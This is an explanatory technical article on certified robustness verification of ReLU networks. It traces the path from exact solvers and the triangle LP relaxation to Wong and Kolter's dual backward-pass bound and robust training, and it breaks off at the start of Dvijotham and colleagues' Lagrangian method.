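# From dual linear programs to CROWN: how neural network verification became a backward pass

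## Verifying a ReLU network as a bounding problem

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing cannot do this because the region contains infinitely many points. The need became pressing with the discovery of adversarial examples, inputs that the network misclassifies even though they are so close to an ordinary input that a person sees no difference. Researchers proposed many defences and judged each one by attacking it, but stronger attacks later broke many of them. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) noted that attackers had broken many of the defences at one recent conference before the review period ended. A proof covers every attack within the region, including those not yet invented.

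In 2017, the programs that could settle the question exactly often needed hours for a network of a few hundred neurons. That year and the next, several groups found much faster methods whose answers carry a guarantee but may be inconclusive. The fastest need little more than a backward pass through the network, like the one that computes gradients in training. Some groups derived these from linear programming theory, others by substituting one inequality into another. All of the methods replace the exact question with a bounding problem.

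### Networks, regions and queries

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Write z₁ = x for the input vector. Each layer then applies a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and each layer except the last follows this with a simple non-linear function:

ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ,  zᵢ = max(ẑᵢ, 0)

The entries of ẑ are the pre-activations, and the entries of z are the activations. The function max(·, 0), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is "on" when its pre-activation is positive and "off" when it is negative. The last layer's output, ẑₖ, has one score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

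A verification query asks whether a stated property of the output holds for every input in a given region. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as an implication: if x lies in a set X, then the output lies in a set Y. For robustness, X usually contains every input that differs from a given image x₀ by at most ε in each pixel, and Y contains the outputs in which the correct class beats all others. Against any one rival class this is a condition on a linear function of the scores. Let c be the vector with 1 in the place of the correct class, −1 in the place of the rival and 0 elsewhere. The rival can never win if

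min cᵀẑₖ > 0, taken over all x in X.

If the minimum is positive for each rival, no input in the region changes the prediction. With ten classes, this requires nine minimisations per image.

Only the sign of the minimum matters, so a verifier doesn't need to find its exact value. A positive lower bound is enough to prove the property. If the bound is negative, the query stays open, because the minimum may still be positive. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if it never certifies a false property. A complete verifier also always reaches a definite answer, given enough time, while an incomplete one may answer "unknown". All the fast methods of 2017 and 2018 are sound but incomplete.

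One small network will serve as an example throughout. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and one hidden layer of two neurons. (With a single hidden layer, the subscripts on ẑ and z can number the neurons instead of the layers.)

ẑ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1, which ranges over [−1, 3]

ẑ₂ = x₁ − x₂, which ranges over [−2, 2]

Consider two outputs, f = z₁ − z₂ and g = z₁ − 2z₂, either of which could represent the difference between two class scores. Checking each on/off combination of the two neurons gives their exact minima. When both neurons are on, f equals 2x₂ + 1, and its minimum is −1, on the edge x₂ = −1. When the first is off and the second is on, f equals x₂ − x₁ with x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, and its minimum is again −1, at (0, −1). When the second neuron is off, f cannot be negative. The minimum of f is therefore −1. The same method gives a minimum of −3 for g, at (1, −1).

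### Exact solvers and what they cost

Two neurons give four cases, and n neurons give up to 2ⁿ. Within each case the network is linear, so the query becomes a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle a single LP well, but the difficulty is the number of cases. Exact verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid solving most of them.

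*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for LPs. It gives each neuron two variables, ẑ and z, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU equation. It repairs a violation by adjusting one of the variables, and splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs to the same pair. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to resolve the rest.

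*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents Planet, a tool that divides the work differently. A SAT solver chooses which neurons are on and which are off, and an LP solver checks whether the choices made so far are compatible. Each contradiction becomes a new clause in the formula, so the search does not repeat it.

Mixed-integer programming hands the whole search to a general-purpose optimiser. Suppose that ẑ must lie between two numbers ℓ and u for every input in the region. These are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. If ℓ ≥ 0 the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off; in both cases it is stable, and a linear equation describes it. Otherwise it is unstable, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe it with a variable a that may only be 0 or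 1:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces z = 0, and setting a = 1 forces z = ẑ.

Katz and colleagues measured how long verification took on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden neurons. They gave eight simple queries to existing solvers, with a four-hour limit. Two of the four logic solvers answered none, the other two answered two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, most of them in under ten seconds. Harder properties took far longer, and the slowest proof on a single network took about 50 hours. For one input point, Reluplex needed six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 could alter the network's advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. Planet had similar limits on a small digit-recognition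 network. It proved in under two minutes that changing the inner pixels of one "3" by up to 8% could not make the network classify it as a 4, but it had no answer for 12% after four hours.

Better engineering can push such limits back, but there is a reason to expect some limit. Katz and colleagues gave a proof that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm with polynomial running time. The proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses, into a network. Each Boolean variable becomes an input, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause with the parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

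1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether the sum can reach their number.

The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues had two gaps. First, it must restrict real-valued inputs to 0 or 1, but the published gadget also allows x = ½. Requiring max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½ fixes this. Second, the proof relies on checking a proposed solution quickly by running the network on it, but *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that guessing real numbers is not an effective procedure without a bound on the length of their representation. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves a polynomial bound. The 2021 version also shows that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single layer.

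Approximating the minimum adversarial distortion is also hard. This distortion is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than roughly ln n for a network of n neurons. Their theorem applies when distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the input's coordinates (the ℓ₁ norm). A fast verifier may still give close estimates on the networks people use, but at least for this norm, it cannot be guaranteed to do so on every network.

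These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier ran two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. On one convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, it averaged 3.5 seconds per image and settled every image in the test set. On a second network with the same architecture but different training, it averaged 136 seconds and left some images undecided at the time limit. The first network had about 121 unstable neurons per image and the second about 546. The time needed for an exact answer seems to follow the number of unstable neurons more closely than the size of the network, and whether a neuron counts as unstable depends on how tight its bounds are.

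### Interval bounds

The simplest way to get ℓ and u is interval arithmetic. Suppose every activation in one layer lies between known lower and upper values. To find the smallest possible pre-activation in the next layer, take the lower value wherever the weight is positive and the upper value wherever it is negative. For the largest, do the reverse. In symbols, with [W]₊ for the positive entries of W and [W]₋ for the negative ones, and with ℓ and u here standing for the bounds on the previous layer's activations:

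lower bound = [W]₊ℓ + [W]₋u + b,  upper bound = [W]₊u + [W]₋ℓ + b

Applying the ReLU to both numbers gives bounds on the activations, which serve as the input bounds for the next layer. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Researchers later used this method in training too, under the name interval bound propagation.

Interval bounds on the first hidden layer are exact when each input varies independently of the others, as Tjeng and colleagues note, so the ranges [−1, 3] and [−2, 2] in the example are the true ones. After the ReLU, z₁ lies in [0, 3] and z₂ in [0, 2], so interval arithmetic gives f ≥ 0 − 2 = −2 and g ≥ 0 − 4 = −4. Both bounds are valid but loose. To reach −2, f would need z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2 at the same time, but z₂ = 2 only at (1, −1), where z₁ = 1. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two neurons share their inputs, and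 in a deep network the resulting error accumulates from layer to layer.

### The triangle relaxation and its linear program

Ehlers found a way to keep those shared inputs in view without splitting into cases. On the interval from ℓ to u, the graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two line segments that meet at the origin. The smallest convex region containing both is a triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and three linear inequalities describe it:

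- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ ẑ
- z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The triangle relaxation replaces the ReLU equation of each unstable neuron with these inequalities and keeps the exact linear equations for stable neurons. Since the triangle contains the whole graph, the values the network computes on any input in the region still satisfy the constraints, but so do many values that no input could produce. The triangle's area is ½·|ℓ|·u, so tighter pre-activation bounds shrink it and remove some of these spurious values.

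Tjeng and colleagues observe that the mixed-integer encoding also yields Ehlers's relaxation if a can take any value between 0 and 1. The constraint z ≤ u·a requires a ≥ z/u, while z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a) bounds a from above, and a suitable a exists exactly when z is on or below the triangle's upper edge. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the relaxation as the convex hull of each non-linearity treated independently, and notes that it is tighter than the one inside Reluplex. Given only ℓ and u, the triangle is the smallest possible convex region for a single neuron, but constraints that link several neurons can tighten the relaxation further.

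The triangles make the whole query linear: the limits on the inputs, the equations between layers, the three inequalities for each unstable neuron and the objective cᵀẑₖ. The query is now a single LP, with no case splits. The LP minimises over a larger set than the original problem, so its minimum cannot exceed the true one. If the LP minimum is positive, the property holds.

In the example, the upper edges of the two triangles are z₁ ≤ ¾(ẑ₁ + 1) and z₂ ≤ ½(ẑ₂ + 2). Minimising f means making z₁ as small and z₂ as large as the triangles allow. The best point is x = (0, −1), where z₁ = 0 and the relaxation allows z₂ = 1.5, although the real neuron outputs 1. The LP minimum of f is therefore −1.5, half a unit below the true minimum. The LP minimum of g is −3, which is also the true minimum. One of the points that reach it is (1, −1), where ẑ₂ equals its upper bound of 2 and the upper edge of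 the triangle meets the ReLU.

| | f = z₁ − z₂ | g = z₁ − 2z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | −1 | −3 |
| LP minimum | −1.5 | −3 |
| Interval bound | −2 | −4 |

Suppose the property to prove is f > −1.25. It is true, but neither the LP nor interval arithmetic can prove it. A complete verifier could then split a neuron into its on and off cases and bound each case separately, a strategy called branch and bound.

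### Counting the linear programs

Writing down the LP requires bounds ℓ and u for every hidden neuron. Interval arithmetic gives initial bounds, and Ehlers tightens them by using the LP to minimise and then maximise each neuron's value in turn. The tighter bounds make the triangles smaller, which can tighten the bounds further, so Planet repeats the process until the gains become small.

Even one round on a network with N hidden neurons and K classes takes 2N LPs for the neurons and K − 1 for the rival classes. That is 604 LPs for each collision-avoidance network. The digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs takes 9,617 per image, or about 96 million for a test set of 10,000 images. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 107,496 units and would take roughly 215,000 LPs per image.

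Some of these LPs are avoidable. The first hidden layer needs none, since interval bounds are already exact there. Tjeng and colleagues also run interval arithmetic first and call the LP solver only for neurons whose stability this leaves undecided. Without this shortcut, the average time to compute bounds for their smaller digit classifier rose from 3.4 to 7.7 seconds per image. But the number of LPs still grows with the network, and so does the size of each one, which has about as many variables as the network has activations. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that practical networks can have millions of neurons, and hence millions of these LPs. Wong and Kolter wanted to use the bounds during training, which means recomputing them as the weights change, and they judged solving even one LP per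 example and rival class intractable.

### Weak duality

A basic fact about linear programs offers a way out. Write an LP in the general form "minimise pᵀv subject to Av ≥ d", where v collects all the variables and each row of A is one constraint. (An equation counts as two inequalities.) Its dual is a second LP: maximise dᵀy subject to Aᵀy = p and y ≥ 0. Weak duality is the statement that dᵀy ≤ pᵀv for every admissible y and every admissible v. The proof takes two lines:

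pᵀv = (Aᵀy)ᵀv = yᵀ(Av), because Aᵀy = p;

yᵀ(Av) ≥ yᵀd, because y ≥ 0 and Av ≥ d.

Any admissible y, however it is chosen, gives a lower bound on the LP minimum and therefore on the true minimum of the network's output. Solving the dual is necessary only to find the best such bound.

The entries of y are weights for adding up the constraints, which can be done by hand in this example. Subtracting z₂ ≤ ½(ẑ₂ + 2) from z₁ ≥ 0 gives f ≥ −½(x₁ − x₂) − 1, which is at least −2 for inputs between −1 and 1, no better than interval arithmetic. We get a tighter bound if we replace z₁ ≥ 0 with the average of z₁ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≥ ẑ₁, which is z₁ ≥ ½(x₁ + x₂ + 1). The terms in x₁ then cancel, leaving f ≥ x₂ − ½ ≥ −1.5, the exact LP minimum. Both calculations prove their bounds without a solver. Good weights are easy to guess for two neurons, and Wong and Kolter found a rule that gives admissible weights for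 a network of any depth.

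## Wong and Kolter: a lower bound from one backward pass

Wong and Kolter's November 2017 paper was mainly about training, and used verification as a means to that end. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on each training image. Wong and Kolter wanted to lower the largest loss that any change of up to ε per pixel could cause, so that the finished network would come with proofs for most of its predictions. Computing this worst-case loss exactly is as hard as exact verification, so they minimised an upper bound on it. The bound had to be quick to compute, and it had to be differentiable so that training could use its gradient to adjust the weights.

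The "adversarial polytope" in the paper's title is the set of all outputs that the network can produce on the input region. This set is usually not convex, and the triangle relaxation encloses it in a larger convex set, the "convex outer" polytope. Wong and Kolter write down the dual of the LP that minimises cᵀẑₖ over this larger set and choose a feasible dual point by a fixed rule, without ever solving the LP.

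### From constraints to a backward network

To form the dual, give every constraint a multiplier. Rearrange each inequality so that it reads "something ≤ 0", multiply it by a non-negative number and add it to the objective. Equations may have multipliers of either sign. As in the proof of weak duality, the total then cannot exceed the objective at any point that satisfies the constraints. The LP needs these multipliers:

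- νᵢ₊₁, of either sign, for the layer equation ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ
- ξ⁺ ≥ 0 and ξ⁻ ≥ 0 for the input limits z₁ ≤ x₀ + ε and z₁ ≥ x₀ − ε
- μ ≥ 0 for z ≥ 0, τ ≥ 0 for z ≥ ẑ, and λ ≥ 0 for the triangle's upper edge, (u − ℓ)z − uẑ + uℓ ≤ 0, at each unstable neuron

The total is a linear function of all the variables z and ẑ, which are now free to take any value. It has a finite minimum only if the coefficient of every variable is zero, and then the constant that remains is the lower bound. Write ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁. Setting the coefficients to zero gives the following conditions:

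- at the output, νₖ = −c
- at a neuron that is always on, ν = ν̂, and at one that is always off, ν = 0
- at an unstable neuron, (u − ℓ)λ − μ − τ = ν̂ and ν = uλ − τ
- at the input, ξ⁺ − ξ⁻ = ν̂₁

Most of this is already a procedure for computing ν from the output back to the input. The procedure starts with −c, multiplies by the transposed weights, and passes the result through neurons that are on while blocking it at neurons that are off. Backpropagation computes gradients the same way. Only the unstable neurons leave a choice, because each has three multipliers that must satisfy two equations.

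Wong and Kolter narrow the choice of multipliers with complementary slackness, which says that at the optimum of an LP a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. The upper edge of the triangle meets the two lower edges only at the corners, where ẑ equals ℓ or u. No other point lies on both the upper edge and a lower edge, so either λ is zero or μ and τ both are. At the corners, λ can be positive together with μ or τ, but combining the upper edge with a lower one only restates that ẑ ≤ u or ẑ ≥ ℓ. Leaving out these combinations doesn't loosen the bound if the relaxation of the earlier layers already implies those limits. Otherwise the bound may be looser, but it is still valid because the restriction only removes some of the admissible multipliers.

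The sign of ν̂ then settles the case. If ν̂ is positive, λ must be ν̂/(u − ℓ) and the other two multipliers are zero, so ν = uν̂/(u − ℓ). If ν̂ is negative, λ is zero and μ and τ share the amount |ν̂| between them. Let α be τ's share, a number between 0 and 1. Then ν = αν̂. The complete rule for an unstable neuron is:

ν = u/(u − ℓ) · ν̂ if ν̂ ≥ 0,  ν = α · ν̂ if ν̂ < 0

This resembles the leaky ReLU, an activation function that multiplies positive and negative inputs by different constants. The dual of the LP is therefore a kind of neural network that runs from output to input with the original weights transposed. It has one free parameter α for each unstable neuron. In the primal problem, α combines the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ into the single constraint z ≥ αẑ.

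### The objective J

Substituting the rule into the remaining constant gives the bound. With [·]₊ for the positive part of a number,

J = −Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − x₀ᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ[ν]₊,

where the first sum runs over the layers and the last over the unstable neurons. J is never greater than the LP minimum, so a positive J proves that the rival class cannot win.

The first two terms together are a linear function of the input, with coefficients −ν̂₁, evaluated at the centre x₀ of the region. The third term subtracts the largest decrease in this function that an attacker could cause by moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. It comes from ξ⁺ and ξ⁻, which are best chosen as the positive and negative parts of ν̂₁. If the region limits the perturbation in a different norm, the dual of that norm replaces the ℓ₁ norm.

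The last term comes from the relaxation. Since ℓ is negative at an unstable neuron, the neuron lowers the bound if its ν is positive and otherwise leaves it unchanged. When ν is positive, the bound uses the triangle's upper edge, which lies above the true ReLU by −uℓ/(u − ℓ) at ẑ = 0. Multiplying this gap by ν̂ gives −ℓν, the amount the neuron subtracts from the bound. If no neuron is unstable, the last term is zero, the network is linear on the whole region, and J equals the true minimum.

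### Fixing α

Every α in [0, 1] satisfies the dual conditions, so by weak duality each one gives a valid lower bound. α can differ between neurons, and maximising J over all the values would raise it to the LP minimum, but that requires an optimisation for every bound. Wong and Kolter instead fix α = u/(u − ℓ). Positive and negative ν̂ then get the same multiplier, and the rule for unstable neurons becomes ν = u/(u − ℓ) · ν̂. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin (2018) uses the same slope and amounts to the same procedure, although they derived it without duality.

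An appendix motivates the choice through conjugate functions. The conjugate of a function f is f*(y) = max (xᵀy − f(x)), with the maximum taken over x, and it gives a second route to the same dual. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, later simplified the argument. For a single unstable neuron it comes down to this. The neuron contributes the term νẑ − ν̂·max(ẑ, 0) to the total, and the bound has to allow for the worst ẑ between ℓ and u. The term consists of two linear pieces, so its minimum lies at one of three points:

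- at ẑ = ℓ, where it equals νℓ
- at ẑ = 0, where it is zero
- at ẑ = u, where it equals (ν − ν̂)u

If ν̂ is positive, raising ν lowers the value at ℓ and raises the value at u. The minimum is therefore largest when the two values are equal, at ν = uν̂/(u − ℓ). It then equals ℓν, the same term that appears in J.

For negative ν̂, the argument doesn't determine α. With ν = αν̂, the contributions at both ends are zero or positive for every α in [0, 1], and their minimum is always zero. The conjugate view therefore explains the factor u/(u − ℓ) only where the dual already required it. The choice of α still changes the vector passed to earlier layers, but no calculation on a single neuron can show whether that change helps. The stronger reason for fixing α at u/(u − ℓ) is that it makes the whole backward network linear, which greatly reduces the work of computing ℓ and u.

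In the small example, the region is centred on x₀ = (0, 0) with ε = 1. For f = z₁ − z₂ the backward pass starts with −1, and multiplying by the output weights gives ν̂ = (−1, 1) at the hidden neurons. Their bounds, [−1, 3] and [−2, 2], give the multipliers ¾ and ½, so ν = (−¾, ½). The first layer's transposed weights turn this into ν̂₁ = (−¼, −5/4). The terms of J are then:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
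| Biases: the first neuron has bias 1 | +0.75 |
| Centre of the region | 0 |
| Perturbation: −1 · (¼ + 5/4) | −1.5 |
| Relaxation charge: −2 · ½, from the second neuron | −1 |
| J | −1.75 |

The bound is better than the −2 from interval arithmetic but worse than the LP minimum of −1.5. The gap to the LP minimum comes entirely from the value of α at the first neuron, since α = ½ would give −1.5. For g = z₁ − 2z₂, the same procedure gives −3.25, while the LP minimum is −3.

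### Bounds for the hidden neurons

Like the LP, J needs ℓ and u for every hidden neuron, but the same formula can compute them. A hidden neuron's pre-activation is the output of a smaller network made up of the layers before it, so J applies to it too. Taking c as the vector that selects the neuron gives ℓ, and reversing the sign of c gives u.

Done naively, this would take a separate backward pass for every neuron, which Algorithm 1 in the paper avoids. Let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix whose entry for each neuron of layer i is 0 if the neuron is always off, 1 if it is always on, and u/(u − ℓ) if it is unstable. With α fixed, the backward network is the matrix product W₁ᵀD₂W₂ᵀD₃W₃ᵀ…, which the computer can build starting from the input end.

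The algorithm starts from the interval bounds on the first hidden layer, which are exact. For each later layer it then does the following:

1. It uses the latest ℓ and u to sort the neurons into on, off and unstable, and forms Dᵢ.
2. It multiplies every matrix kept from the earlier layers by DᵢWᵢᵀ, and starts new ones for this layer's biases and unstable neurons.
3. It adds up the terms of J for all the neurons of the next layer at once, which gives their ℓ and u.

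The upper and lower bounds come from the same matrices, because negating c negates every ν. Only the relaxation term needs a second calculation. Each layer's bounds depend on those of the layers before it, so looseness in the early layers enlarges the triangles in the later ones.

Two terms in the bound require most of the computation. The term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ contains absolute values, so the algorithm has to compute each entry of ν̂₁ separately, which takes one vector for every input coordinate, or 784 for an MNIST handwritten digit. The relaxation term contains positive parts, so it takes one vector for every unstable neuron. The biases need only one vector per layer. The computation resembles an ordinary pass through the network with a very large batch of inputs. If most neurons are unstable, the batch size and the computation per vector both grow with the network, so the total grows with the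 square of the number of hidden neurons.

### The robust loss

Training requires a single loss that accounts for every incorrect class. Let Jⱼ be the lower bound on the true class's lead over class j, with Jⱼ = 0 when j is the true class. Wong and Kolter prove in Theorem 2 that the worst-case loss over the region is at most the ordinary loss evaluated at the scores −Jⱼ.

The proof uses two properties of the loss. Adding the same number to every score must leave it unchanged, as it does for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. One may therefore subtract the true class's score from all of them, after which each rival's score is minus the true class's lead and is at most −Jⱼ for every input in the region. The loss must also rise when a rival's score rises, so putting in the largest values that the bounds allow can only overestimate it. For cross-entropy the upper bound is

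log(1 + Σ exp(−Jⱼ)), summed over the rival classes.

If f in the example were the lead over a single rival, the true worst-case loss would be log(1 + e¹) ≈ 1.31, and the bound J = −1.75 would give an upper bound on that loss of log(1 + e¹·⁷⁵) ≈ 1.91, which training lowers. J and the formulas for ℓ and u consist of matrix products, absolute values and positive parts, so standard software can differentiate them with respect to the weights. Gradient descent can reduce the bound on the loss by making the network more robust or by making it easier to bound, for instance by having fewer unstable neurons.

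The same certificate also works on inputs whose true class is unknown. Suppose an attacker has altered an image by at most ε per pixel, and the network's prediction on the altered image is certified at radius ε. The original image lies within that radius, so the network must give it the same prediction. A detector that flags every uncertified input therefore catches every attack of this size that changes the prediction, but it also flags some harmless images.

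### What training with the bound achieved

Wong and Kolter's data sets included MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures, and HAR, smartphone sensor readings labelled with the wearer's activity. For MNIST, they trained a network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units. Training took about five hours on one GPU. Their strongest attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back when it leaves the allowed region. PGD finds some of the inputs that fool a network, so it gives a lower limit on the worst-case error, while the robust error bound gives an upper limit.

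| Data and ε | Training | Test error | Error under PGD | Robust error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

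On MNIST, robustness improves greatly and ordinary accuracy falls only slightly. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary test error more than doubles. For all three robust networks in the table, the error under attack is close to the proven bound, which leaves little doubt about how robust they are.

Tjeng and colleagues later used their exact verifier to find that the true worst-case error in the MNIST case is 4.38%, so about 1.4% of the test images are safe but have no certificate from the dual bound. The gap widens for larger perturbations. Networks of the same design trained for ε = 0.2 had a dual bound of 17.50% and a true error of 10.68%, and at ε = 0.4 the figures were 62.49% and 48.98%.

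The rows for standard training show how much these results depend on training. On an ordinary MNIST network, the bound certifies no images at ε = 0.1, although PGD fails on nearly a fifth of them. Tjeng and colleagues found the same weakness in other incomplete verifiers: on small MNIST networks not trained for such verifiers, the best certified radius for changes of up to ε per pixel was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. The dual bound is tight mainly on networks trained to suit it, so it is of limited use for checking a network that someone else has already trained.

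### Scaling to larger networks

The 2017 method scales quadratically with the number of hidden units. Training the MNIST network took gigabytes of memory, even though it has only 4,804 hidden units. In the 2018 follow-up, Wong and colleagues improved the scaling, extended the method to other architectures and tried to make the trained networks more robust.

They first broke the dual into interchangeable parts. Each operation in the network gets a "dual layer", made up of a rule for passing ν backwards and an amount to subtract from the bound. A linear layer passes ν back through Wᵀ and contributes the bias term. A ReLU multiplies ν by D and contributes the relaxation term. Software can assemble the dual of a whole network from these parts, much as automatic differentiation assembles a gradient. This also works for residual networks (ResNets), whose skip connections carry a layer's output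 past the layers that follow it. In the dual network, these connections run in the opposite direction. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to aid training, fits the scheme if its statistics are held fixed, but it made the bounds worse because it centres the pre-activations near zero, where neurons are unstable.

To reduce the computation, they used random projections. A Cauchy random variable has a bell-shaped distribution with tails so heavy that it has no mean. If each entry of a vector v is multiplied by an independent standard Cauchy variable, the sum of the results is distributed like a single standard Cauchy variable scaled by ‖v‖₁. The median absolute value of many such sums is therefore an estimate of ‖v‖₁. This lets the algorithm send a fixed number of random vectors through the dual network and take a median, instead of sending one vector for every pixel. The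 relaxation term splits into a sum of absolute values, which the same method estimates, and a plain sum, which needs one more vector.

With a fixed number of projections, the time and memory required grow linearly with the size of the network. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact computation ran out of memory at a little over 50,000 hidden units, while the projected version handled 4.2 million in under a second. The estimates do little harm to training. On the small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, training with 50 projections gave a robust error bound of 4.99%, against 4.48% for exact training, and even 10 projections gave comparable results. With 10, one pass over the training data took less than a minute and under 700 MB of memory.

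The median of random estimates is not a guaranteed bound, however, so Wong and colleagues used the estimates only in training and computed the exact bound at test time, when there are no gradients to store. They also derived a bound that holds with high probability, for networks too large for the exact one. Their worked example uses 10 estimators with 200 projections each to be 99% sure of a certificate on the 2017 MNIST network. That is 2,000 random vectors, more than the 784 that handle the input exactly, so this version can only help on much larger networks.

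The third change was to train cascades, sequences of networks in which each one learns only from the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time the cascade returns the answer of the first network that certifies its own prediction. Wong and colleagues introduced cascades because the robust loss penalises large weights so heavily that many filters in the trained networks shrink to zero, leaving capacity unused.

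On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they obtained these error rates:

| ε | Network | Single: robust error bound | Single: test error | Cascade: reported robust error | Cascade: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | small | 52.75% | 38.91% | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| 2/255 | large | 46.59% | 31.28% | 38.84% | 36.08% |
| 2/255 | ResNet | 46.11% | 31.72% | 36.41% | 35.93% |
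| 8/255 | small | 79.25% | 72.24% | 71.71% | 71.71% |
| 8/255 | large | 83.43% | 80.56% | 79.24% | 79.14% |
| 8/255 | ResNet | 78.22% | 71.33% | 70.95% | 70.77% |

The best earlier bound at ε = 2/255 was 80%, from Dvijotham and colleagues. They verified existing networks rather than training them against the bound, so the difference reflects training as much as the bounding method. The paper's headline figures, 36.4% at ε = 2/255 and 3.1% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, both come from cascades. The best single networks reached 46.1% and 3.7%.

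The cascade figures are not proper guarantees. Each network's certificate is sound on its own, but a small change to the input can also change which network's prediction the cascade uses. Suppose the first network predicts "dog" for an image x but cannot certify it, and the second network certifies x as "cat". The cascade outputs "cat" and counts x as certified. An attacker may still be able to move x slightly, to a point x′ where the first network does certify "dog", and the cascade then outputs "dog". The single-network columns don't have this problem.

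For single networks, the follow-up resolves the objection about computation. Its largest CIFAR-10 model has 107,496 hidden units, over twenty times as many as the 2017 MNIST network, and one pass over the training data took about 28 minutes. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet scale the method to ImageNet, the standard large photograph dataset.

Accuracy is the harder limit. At ε = 8/255, the perturbation size used in most work on attacks, the best single network misclassifies 71% of unaltered images, and the large network does worse than the small one. The best network trained against attacks, without any proof, had an error of 53% under the strongest attacks of the time. Loose verification of the finished network explains little of the poor accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues examined a ResNet trained by this method at ε = 8/255 and found a true worst-case error between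 77.29% and 77.60%, compared with the dual bound of 78.52%. The network did misclassify nearly all the images without a certificate, either unaltered or after a small change. An exact solver could have certified only about one more image in a hundred, so any large improvement had to come from training a different network.

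## Dvijotham and colleagues: optimising the Lagrangian dual directly

Wong and Kolter's bound is tight mainly on networks trained to suit it. In March 2018, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, which describes a method for verifying existing networks without retraining them. They wanted it to cover any feedforward network with any activation function, including smooth ones such as the sigmoid, which the solvers of the time handled badly. They also wanted an "anytime" method, one that the user can stop at any moment and still have a valid bound. Their method searches for the best dual point, whereas Wong and Kolter pick one by a fixed rule.

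### The Lagrangian of the original problem

Dvijotham and colleagues skip the triangle relaxation and attach multipliers directly to the original, non-convex problem. They need only two kinds: μ for the linear layers and λ for the activations. Their paper maximises the violation of a property. In minimisation form, as in De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, and with h for the activation function, the Lagrangian is

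L = cᵀ(Wₖ₋₁zₖ₋₁ + bₖ₋₁) + Σ μᵢᵀ(ẑᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁zᵢ₋₁ − bᵢ₋₁) + Σ λᵢᵀ(zᵢ − h(ẑᵢ)),

where both sums run over the hidden layers.

When the variables take the values the network computes for an input, every bracket in the two sums is zero and L equals the output cᵀẑₖ. We write d(μ, λ) for the minimum of L when the variables are chosen independently, with the input anywhere in its region, each ẑ anywhere in [ℓ, u] and each z anywhere in [h(ℓ), h(u)]. These choices include the values the network computes for every input in the region, so d(μ, λ) cannot exceed the true minimum of cᵀẑₖ.

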